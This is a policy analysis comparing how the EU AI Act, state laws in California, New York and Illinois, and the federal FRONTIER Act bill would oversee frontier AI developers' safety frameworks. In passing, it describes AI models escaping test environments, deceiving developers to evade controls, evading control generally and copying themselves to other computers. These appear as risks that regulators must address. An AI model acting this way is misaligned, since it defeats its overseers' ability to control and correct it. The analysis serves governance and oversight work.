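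According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from development. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment before release could fall under either provision. Many of a frontier model's most dangerous moments may come before release, so the answer affects how much of the problem the AI Office can address.

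The title of the requests was also confusing. Each was called "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the amended Act, a company need not answer a simple request when the AI Office is investigating an AI system, such as a chatbot, although it must not lie if it does. When the Office is investigating the underlying model, Article 91 requires an answer, and the Commission can fine a company that gives none. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, which fits Article 91, but a developer that looked up "simple request" in the Act could easily have concluded that it didn't have to answer.

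The Commission is also preparing to do its own testing. It is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on reporting by the German outlet Heise. So far, the only known uses of the new powers are requests for information, so nobody has yet seen how the Office would argue in a formal case that a framework is inadequate.

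### Can one institution do all of this?

The Commission chose the experts who led the drafting of the code, judged their work and now enforces the duties that the code explains. If the code proves weak, the officials best placed to notice will have a reason to defend their earlier decision. An outside agency that reviewed the code each year would have less reason to defend it.

The Commission also has goals that could conflict with enforcing the Act. Virkkunen is responsible both for enforcement and for Europe's "tech sovereignty", which includes building up a European AI industry. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will likewise support both "innovation and adoption" and the testing of models. Britain took offshore safety away from its energy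 department because of this kind of conflict. In AI the conflict is less direct, because most leading developers are American and the Commission has little reason to protect them. It might still be tempted to go easy on Mistral, which is French, or to be too hard on Mistral's rivals.

Trade is a more serious source of pressure. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, so the commissioners who would approve a large fine on an American developer also have to deal with Washington's response. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The Google fine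 suggests that the Commission can withstand some pressure. But delaying an AI investigation is much less visible than cancelling a fine, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the Commission was delaying for political reasons or to be careful.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than politics does. According to Soares, it has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If the safety team were split equally among the eight companies Soares names, each would get fewer than five people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, an increase of about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office but don't guarantee any money. They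 also give it the new job of supervising many chatbots and other systems that developers build on their own models.

Supporters of this arrangement can point to the British nuclear industry, where several regulators made incompatible demands and none was in charge. In the EU, a frontier developer has one supervisor for its models, and usually the same one for the products it builds on them. The AI Office staff who review its framework also learn what other developers are doing, so they can tell whether its precautions are unusually weak. They can pass what they learn to whoever next revises the code. A separate agency would lose some of these advantages, and the *Meroni* doctrine would limit how much discretion the EU could give it.

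The EU's Court of Justice provides an outside check on the Commission. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a developer can also challenge a decision to restrict its model. This protects companies if the Commission is too strict, but it does much less for members of the public who think the Commission is too lenient, because EU courts seldom force it to open a case.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can press the Commission to act. If the panel believes that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. An alert would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a danger quietly, but the Commission selects the panel's members and doesn't have to act on their warnings. The panel first met only in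 the summer of 2026, so its influence is untested.

### How much a developer can know in advance

The code specifies quite precisely which documents developers have to write and when to send them, but it is much less precise about what developers have to prove in them. *Global AI Governance Overview* finds that the code requires measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk, but gives too little guidance on turning these requirements into a working system.

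Suppose a developer decides that a model is acceptable if it gives an untrained person no more than a 1% better chance of making a known biological weapon. The developer explains the figure in its framework, tests the model, finds an improvement of 0.8% and releases the model. It has stayed within its own limit and may have followed every step in the code. The AI Office could still conclude that the limit should have been 0.1%, but the developer couldn't have found that figure in any official text. The Office would have no agreed figure to rely on and might have to defend its choice in court.

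Leaving the level open has some advantages. Nobody knows how to measure such a chance to within a fraction of a percentage point, and a number written into the code in 2025 might already look wrong. Developers can also try different methods, which the AI Office can compare. Over time, the Office's questions and decisions may show what it considers enough, much as inspectors' guidance does for British nuclear operators.

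For now, developers have few decisions to learn from. A developer can't get a binding ruling that its framework is adequate, and it can't safely treat the AI Office's silence as approval. By contrast, when an aircraft manufacturer applies for approval of a new design, EASA tells it which requirements the design must meet. The AI Office could give developers some of this certainty without new legislation by publishing anonymised examples of frameworks it found too weak, with its reasons. The examples would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but a company could still check its own limits against them before training its next model.

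## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: publication, a rule-making office, and outside audits

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that make the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. New York is also creating an office that can write more detailed rules, and Illinois will require a yearly audit by an outside firm. But each developer still sets its own thresholds, and state officials have no clear power to show that a developer accepts too much risk, which the EU's AI Office can at least try to do.

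### California makes a developer's promises enforceable

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally powerful model without writing a safety framework, but it would still have to publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents.

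SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these internal risks every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The law therefore clearly covers models that a company uses but hasn't released, whereas lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers them.

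The legislature defined what counts as a catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, committed by a model without meaningful human oversight
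- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This defines how bad an outcome must be but sets no limit on how likely a developer may let it become. A company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident and one that accepts a 1 in a million chance can both write a valid framework.

SB 53 gives duties to three state bodies, but requires none of them to judge whether a framework is good enough. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives the summaries on internal use. It also reviews reports of "critical safety incidents", which developers must normally submit within 15 days of discovery. From 2027, it will produce an anonymised report on these incidents each year. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the legislature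 has to pass them. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public or breaks its own framework.

The Attorney General can challenge a weak framework indirectly, by arguing either that it leaves out a required topic or that the developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. A developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its statement has a defence, so an honest mistake about where to draw a threshold would probably not lead to a penalty.

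The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, compared with about 11 days for the maximum EU fine. A company that committed many violations could owe much more, and a public lawsuit might hurt it more than the fines.

Even so, California's law makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, which would otherwise bring only criticism. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises monthly tests breaks the law if it misses one, while a company that promises tests "where appropriate" probably doesn't if it skips a month. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 separately from its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce the commitments in that policy.

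Publication puts some pressure on developers to avoid vague frameworks, because researchers and customers can compare them. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, even if their employer has followed its framework. The legislature says in its findings that the aim is more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

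The definition of a critical safety incident limits what the state learns. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, would count only if the models had also deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

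### California's rules for private auditors and verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the private firms that check AI companies. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to register with California's Government Operations Agency from January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These are mainly compliance audits, which examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, suggest remedies for any failings where appropriate, and explain what it couldn't check. The report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to share it with the state or the public.

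An auditor can't examine its own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have stopped an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could be hired the day after they finish. The prospect of a well-paid job could discourage a harsh report, much as control over pay could at Boeing.

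SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which come closer to reviewing adequacy. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines IVOs by their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. It must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies. It reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and independence, but doesn't have to report what it found about any developer.

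The developer can pay its IVO at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to approve everything. A developer that chooses among several IVOs could still prefer the one with the least demanding method, and the others would notice. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO whose conduct casts doubt on its integrity or competence, but that power is hard to use when experts reasonably disagree about methods.

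An earlier draft of California's law would have given the state more control. It proposed a commission that would have published minimum standards for compliance and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission and no such standards, so California will decide who is qualified to judge an AI model without specifying what the model has to achieve.

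The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the new system "voluntary". A developer that expects lawsuits might still pay for a review, because the fact that an auditor examined a model under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from that model.

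### New York's office can ask for more information

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

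The amendments replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one based closely on California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. They cover the same topics, but New York's text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, and SB 53 doesn't. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers can manage such differences easily, because meeting the stricter requirement will usually satisfy the other.

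New York's main innovation is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The Act's *Rulemaking authority* section (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act without a new vote by the legislature. The office can also consider adding reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or give more details after an incident.

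The office has several smaller powers. Developers need its agreement to change the quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risks, a choice that SB 53 leaves to them. The office can accept a federal reporting rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least as strict. From 2028 it will send state leaders a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the Act, whereas California's Department of Technology has to advise on only three definitions.

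Neither the framework duties nor the rule-making section lets the office approve or reject a framework. The office could argue that a rule setting a minimum threshold would "implement" the duty to have thresholds, but a court might well disagree, because the Act requires developers to describe the thresholds they use and the rule-making section's examples all concern information.

A separate section looks more like licensing. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its "required share". These payments cover the office's administrative costs (BillTrack50, 2026). The office decides what the statement must contain, and the developer has to renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes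 materially. The office could presumably refuse to treat an incomplete statement as filed, but unlike a British nuclear operator, the developer doesn't have to convince an inspector that its product is safe.

The office and the Attorney General each enforce certain duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. BillTrack50 gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

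The office didn't have a name when Davis Polk wrote its summary. It can start making rules on 1 January 2027, the same day developers' duties begin, so developers will probably have only the statute to follow at first and learn about additional requirements later.

In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, a supporter of the Act who had introduced the amendments, proposed another bill that would expand the office's role by requiring it to write minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028. The bill's stated purpose is to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). The office would consult developers, academics and civil society, and review its standards every year.

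This bill would add the outside standard that the current law lacks. It would also leave the office to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, much as HSE did in Britain. The superintendent of financial services, who is not elected, would be responsible for the result. The bill doesn't require the office to approve each framework, so a developer might not learn that its framework fell short until the office took action against it.

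### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois copied most of the law from California and New York but added a requirement, found in no other state, that large developers hire an independent firm each year to "audit their compliance" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

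Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same start date for the audits. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report from June, put the first audits in 2027, but the law firms are more likely to be right.

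The audits appear to test whether developers comply, not whether their frameworks are adequate. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes the auditors' task as assessing compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from trusting companies' own reports to independent verification. This is an improvement, because an outsider who reads a published framework can't see whether staff ran the promised tests.

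Unlike audits under AB 1405, Illinois audits go to state authorities. Developers must send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, publish a redacted version, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, Hoodline reports. The act also sets requirements for the auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Both offices also receive incident reports within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

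Audits are yearly, but developers can change their frameworks much more often, as Anthropic does. An auditor would have to check each decision against the version in force when it was made, and would often report months after the model had gone on sale.

The table shows how each of the three states divides the work. Illinois's law closely follows California's, and its reports go to the Attorney General, who is therefore the likely enforcer.

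| Task | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the duties | Legislature | Legislature; the office can add rules | Legislature |
| Set the risk thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Receive incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Audit compliance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Private auditor hired by the developer, yearly from 2028 |
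| Judge adequacy | No public body; voluntary review by an IVO | No public body | No public body |
| Enforce | Attorney General | The office and the Attorney General | Probably the Attorney General |

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. That could change if New York's office writes its own rules or if Congress overrides the state laws.

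### A developer weakens its threshold

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. In early 2028, the developer's new model scores 85%. On 1 March the developer raises the threshold to 90%, and on 10 March it releases the model without the extra safeguards.

California gives the company until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the public sees the change. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the day of release, but the summary might not mention the old threshold. SB 53 doesn't clearly settle which framework binds the company during those three weeks. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework, with its 80% threshold, still applied and that the company had broken it.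 A careful company would avoid this argument by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

After that, the Attorney General would have few grounds to sue. SB 53 requires a justification but doesn't say what makes one good enough. If the company wrote that the old test had proved too easy, and reasonably believed it, the change would probably be lawful. If internal messages showed that the real reason was a rival's launch date, the Attorney General could sue the company for making a misleading statement, but not for making the model more dangerous to the public.

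New York has the same 30-day rule. By then its office could have made a rule requiring developers to send it each new framework, so its staff might notice the change quickly. The staff could not order the company to go back to 80%, but they could recommend amending the law or, if Gounardes's bill passed, write a minimum standard that ruled out a 90% threshold. The deadline for that standard would be four months after the change.

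In Illinois, the auditor would compare the release with the framework. If the new version of the framework was properly in force on 10 March, the company would pass, because 85% is below 90%. The audit would be much more useful if the model had really scored 92% and a manager had hidden that result by leaving it out of the summary. In California or New York, the result might come out only if an employee reported it. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the test records could find it and tell the Attorney General.

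None of the three states would require anyone to decide whether 90% is a safe threshold. Once California has designated IVOs, the developer could ask one for an opinion, but it could ignore advice to go back to 80% and keep selling the model.

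## Bills in the US Congress: Commerce writes minimum requirements and licensed private bodies judge adequacy

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are good enough. None of the three state laws requires an outside judgement of this kind. A developer could reject an IVO's advice without penalty, unless the Secretary of Commerce found the danger imminent and suspended the model.

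Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to the House's energy and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and was still pending in September. It reworks part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that the two published seven weeks earlier. A group of House Democrats had refused to support that draft, writing in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

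### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power and money. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
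| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with Commerce; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire an IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate |

California's main duties start at $500 million of annual revenue, so the bill would reach some well-funded start-ups that California's law misses. But the bill's top tier, like California's law, depends on revenue, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion over three years would escape the adequacy review, however dangerous its model was.

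The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It covers theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Commerce could raise the thresholds for each tier but not lower them, which could become a problem as training gets more efficient. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model with no duties under the bill, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover it.

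### Three sets of rules in 180 days

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days, including time for public comment, to write three sets of delegated rules. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The second would govern how IVOs get and lose their licences. The third would specify which changes to a model require a new report and which changes to a framework require a public justification.

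The deadline looks unrealistic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took 40 months to write one safety management rule, even with an international standard to work from.

The minimum requirements could matter most, because the Under Secretary must review them every year and they could supply the outside standard that the state laws lack. It is unclear how far they could go. They must cover every topic in a developer's framework, including its risk thresholds, so the Under Secretary might be able to rule out a threshold that is too high. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

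According to the sponsors' summary, frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that lists what a framework must contain doesn't mention them. The penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to breaches of that section, so a developer could argue that it owes no penalty for falling short of the minimum requirements. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence to the bill.

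### An auditor for compliance and an IVO for adequacy

The yearly compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. It can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. It reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework.

An IVO has a harder job and must apply to the Under Secretary for a licence. Its application sets out the tests and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date and how it will check that developers correct their mistakes. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

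Once hired, the IVO gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and it examines models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new evidence undermines a favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a further report.

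Under the bill, a developer could owe $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but there is no penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendation or failing the test of acceptable risk. Suppose the IVO recommends stronger security before a model's release, and the developer answers that it disagrees and will release the model anyway. Even if the IVO writes that this response is inadequate, the developer would owe nothing if it had given the IVO access, represented the facts accurately and published the redacted report on time.

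Publicity or the fear of lawsuits might still change the developer's mind. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that outside testing is enough. Testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

An IVO would also have reasons to be both lenient and strict. As in California, a lenient IVO may win more business. The bill forbids compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. But an IVO must lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable protection. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a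 reason to report problems.

The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone killed, could sue only for wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But it also means that victims could not sue an IVO for carelessness.

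Adequacy reviews could take years to begin. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December 2027. If the first IVO then got its licence in June 2028, developers would have until June 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until December 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, developers would never have to get an adequacy review.

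### Benefits that outweigh the risk

IVOs would judge frameworks by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Congress would at least be stating a principle, which neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws do. But the principle permits a great deal of risk if the anticipated benefits are large.

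Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000. If the reviewer values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefit, so the model passes easily.

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, 100 times its cost. A British nuclear operator would have to adopt it, because the British test compares the cost and benefit of each additional precaution. The FRONTIER Act's test compares the model's total benefit with its remaining risk, so a model that already passes would not need the safeguard.

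A reviewer could reach a different answer from the same facts, because the bill doesn't specify how to value a life, or whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths should count as worse than the certain loss of 1,000 lives. It also doesn't specify whether the benefits include the developer's profits or an American lead over China. The test adds gains and losses together, even though the people who gain from a model may be different from those it endangers.

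The test is reasonable in that a model that helps to cure common diseases might justify some danger, and a fixed limit on risk would not account for that benefit. AI could also reduce other catastrophic risks, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. But benefits are much easier to predict than rare disasters, and developers have a strong incentive to predict large benefits. German banks understated the risk of ordinary loans when doing so let them hold less capital, and AI developers will be similarly tempted to overstate the value of their products.

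### From a referral to an emergency order

If an IVO concludes that a model's lack of acceptable protection poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use, and can also act without a referral. The following dates show how a dispute might proceed.

| Date | Step |
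|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 4 March | Deadline for the IVO to tell the Secretary |
| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 16 March | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 15 April | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would lapse |
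| 17 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on fresh findings |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. During that time the developer can argue in court that the power is unconstitutional, but it can't bring an ordinary challenge until the Secretary issues a final order. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

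A developer that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The developer would at least deal with a single authority, because the bill would stop every other federal official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model on these grounds.

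The definition of "imminent" could make the Secretary's power to suspend models too broad or too narrow. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under the literal wording, a risk is present as soon as it exists, even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could suspend almost any model with such a risk. If a court gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning, the Secretary could act only when a disaster was close, not when an IVO had merely found a model inadequate.

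### Judges after Loper Bright

Judges would settle that question, and they no longer have to accept the government's answer. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored them. The statute allowed the government to require observers on boats, but didn't clearly require herring boats to pay for them. For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may give weight to an agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

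Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by authorising it to define a term. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within this power and gave good reasons. Courts also continue to give agencies some latitude on facts, so a judge would be unlikely to recalculate the chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The difference matters for the benefit test. Suppose the Under Secretary refuses a licence because the applicant's method would allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, and the applicant sues. The government argues that a disaster on this scale deserves extra weight, and the applicant replies that Congress wrote "outweigh" without mentioning extra weight. Before 2024, a court would probably have found both readings reasonable and upheld the Under Secretary's. Now the court would decide which reading is better. The government could point out that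 the bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for IVOs' assessments, but the bill doesn't explicitly let the Under Secretary refine Congress's definition of acceptable risk.

In most cases, therefore, several bodies would share the decision. Congress would set a comparative standard without numerical thresholds, and the Under Secretary would decide which methods of making the comparison were good enough for a licence. An IVO would apply its method to a particular framework, and the developer would decide whether to act on the result. The Secretary could overrule the developer only in an emergency, and judges would make the final decision on what the statute means.

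Judges would also hear more challenges to strict decisions than to lenient ones. A developer can challenge an order, and an IVO can challenge the loss of its licence, but somebody endangered by a lenient assessment would have great difficulty bringing a case. Congress could clarify the standard by telling the Under Secretary to set the acceptable level of risk in rules. That would keep judges from setting the level through their own reading of "outweigh", but it would give the most political decision in the system to an official whom the Senate never confirmed.

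### An office created in a definition

Critics have also noted that the bill gives few details about the office it depends on. One line in its definitions creates the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would appoint. The President chooses other under secretaries of commerce, and the Senate must approve them. The bill doesn't authorise any money for the office or give it special powers to hire technical experts. Large developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of registering them and couldn't fund the licensing of IVOs.

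The June draft was much more generous. It gave most of the same work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing testing and standards body within Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office shows that the draft devoted part of its opening subtitle to CAISI. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. It would also have let CAISI pay experts above the normal civil service scale. But CAISI had lost prominent staff by the summer of 2026, so relying on it would also have been risky.

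The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The new office the Act creates would have to find a leader, hire staff and write three sets of rules in the same 180 days. It would then have to judge whether every element of an IVO's technical plan was adequate. If it lacked the experts to do that, it would have to trust the applicants, much as the FAA trusted Boeing's account of the 737 MAX.

The bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this odd because employees could confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary but would have no protection if they lost their jobs for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects instead that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The confidential channel is for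 safety incidents, and a developer can break the rules without causing one.

### What would happen to the state laws

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. According to the sponsors' summary, this clause targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The text is less clear, because "new" could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes. A court would have to decide whether it does, in which case the existing laws would stay in force. State attorneys general could still receive reports under the federal law and sue developers that broke it.

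The June draft's ban on state laws would have expired after three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill's ban has no end date but covers fewer subjects. It leaves states free to regulate privacy, consumer protection, children's safety and their own use of AI. These exceptions won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

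Technology companies want one national standard. In support, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do it. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports this as an online safety example, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state age-verification laws in place. The case for replacing the three state laws on catastrophic risk is weaker because they are so similar.

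Trahan has since changed her mind about the ban. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November.

A national minimum of this kind would let New York's office go further than Commerce, but somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is clearly weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but other rules are harder to compare. If a state made developers publish test results that federal law allowed them to redact, the public would learn more, but so might an attacker, and it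 isn't obvious which law would protect people better.

### Rival proposals

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, at least in part. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which evaluators would register with the government and only a judge could suspend a model. Requiring a judge would protect a developer from a Secretary who wanted to punish it for political reasons. But the government would have to prove its case first, and there might not be time for a hearing if a model was already copying itself to other computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop the model first, and a judge would review the decision weeks later.

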